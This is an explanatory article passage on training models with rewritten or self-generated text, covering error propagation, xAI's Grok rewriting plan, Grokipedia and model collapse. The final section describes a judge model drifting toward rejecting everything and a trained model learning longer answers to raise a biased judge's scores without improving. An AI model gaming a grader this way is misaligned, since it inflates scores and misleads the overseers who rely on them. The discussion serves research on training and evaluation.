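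A rewriter can also correct some errors. If 95 web pages give the right year for a battle and five give a wrong one, a model that has learned from all of them can fix the five. But if 70 pages copied the same mistake and only 30 are right, the rewriter will probably change the 30 to match, and every page in the new collection will be wrong. The new collection will also be harder to repair than the original, because it no longer contains the disagreement that could have alerted someone to the problem.

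Anything a rewriter adds to a document has to come from other text it has learned from, a source it consults, or invention. If the rewriter has learned more about the subject than the document's author knew, the additions may be very useful. They are new information to another model that later trains on them, but not to the rewriter, so a model that trains on its own rewrites is mostly learning from itself.

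A rewriter can also pass on its own habits, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the model that generates training data and the prompts it receives affect the traits of the model trained on that data. The study used ordinary training on examples, so it can't show whether the same happens in reinforcement learning. But habits don't always transfer. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a third habit, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, depended little on which model had written the answers.

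### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk proposed an ambitious version of this idea for Grok, his company xAI's language model. In a post on 20 June 2025, which Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, he said xAI would have the next version of Grok rewrite all of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage".

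Grok could delete errors that conflict with better evidence elsewhere in its training data, but it would tend to keep errors that most of its sources share. It could fill gaps in one document with information from another document or a web search, but it could not add information that nobody has recorded.

Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to post "divisive facts" for the retraining, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. Those posts could add information because they would come from outside the original data. But they would come only from people who chose to answer Musk, and someone would have to check them against evidence independent of Grok. Otherwise the retraining could add errors as easily as it removed them.

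In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits. It started from a copy of Wikipedia, to which Grok adds details and articles, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). Readers can suggest corrections but can't make them. *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, describes an analysis of 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. The analysts found no edits accepted or rejected after 24 April 2026. Grokipedia has since begun updating articles again, including those on Barack Obama and Musk, according to Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

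In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) reports many errors but also considers Grokipedia good at finding obscure details online, and suggests that Wikipedia could learn from this. One would expect these mixed results from a model that can gather recorded claims more easily than it can tell which are wrong. However, Grokipedia is a website for readers, and its existence doesn't show whether xAI has trained any version of Grok on rewritten text.

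### Training on a model's own output

Suppose a developer trains a model, has it write a new training set, trains the next model on that set, and repeats the process without adding outside information. The data processing inequality applies to every round, so the models' information about the world can't increase. In practice it falls, and researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, in which models trained mainly on their own output lose rare patterns first while their errors reinforce themselves.

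Rare facts can disappear by chance alone when a model is trained on another model's output. For example, say a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 rare facts, each in a different document. A model learns the exact frequency of everything in the collection and generates 1,000 new documents. Each rare fact appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The next model can't recover the missing facts because they aren't in its training data.

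| Rounds of training | Facts left if new text replaces the old | Facts left if the original documents stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 2 | 47 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 16 | 100 |

After ten rounds, the 16 surviving facts appear in an average of about six documents each. The text would still look normal to a reader who didn't know what was missing. This model copies frequencies perfectly, but a real one also makes mistakes, which would become training data for the next round.

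The right-hand column illustrates the main reply to fears of collapse. Li and colleagues, citing Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), report that the decline is worst when generated text gradually replaces real text, and that mixing real data into every round can limit it. Replacement is an extreme assumption for the web, because old pages don't disappear when a model writes new ones.

Keeping the real data preserves what it contains, but doesn't correct its errors or fill its gaps. Rare facts can also become rarer. In the example, if the developer keeps both sets, a fact that the first model leaves out goes from one document in 1,000 to one in 2,000. This fits a result by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) that training sets with a lot of generated text can make a model worse at learning rare patterns.

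### A judge that drifted

A model that judges text can get worse in a similar loop. Li and colleagues trained one to decide whether a chatbot's answers met the user's requirements, such as being concise or following a set format. In one version, the judge had to work out the requirements from the conversation, with no list to check them against. The researchers then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts.

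Li and colleagues describe a judge that accepted fewer answers in every round, until it rejected nearly everything. The answers had not changed, and each of the judge's criticisms looked plausible when read alone. They report this as an observation from ongoing work and give no figures, so it is an illustration more than a test.

They are only partly right to say that the inequality predicts this kind of decline. The loss of information is consistent with it, because a judge that rejects every answer gives no information about which answers are good. But a judge that accepted every answer would be equally uninformative, so the inequality can't explain why this one became stricter rather than more lenient.

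Their remedy is to keep the judge fixed while the model it judges improves. They cite an Anthropic system in which one model proposes solutions and a separate, unchanging model evaluates them. This system did much better than a single model doing both. The fixed rules of chess played the same role for AlphaZero.

A fixed judge can still be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that random mistakes in a judge's verdicts tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias accumulates. If a judge slightly prefers long answers, the model will learn to write longer ones, and its scores will rise even if the answers get no better. A person could find the problem by reading a sample of the answers, but it won't show up in the judge's own verdicts.
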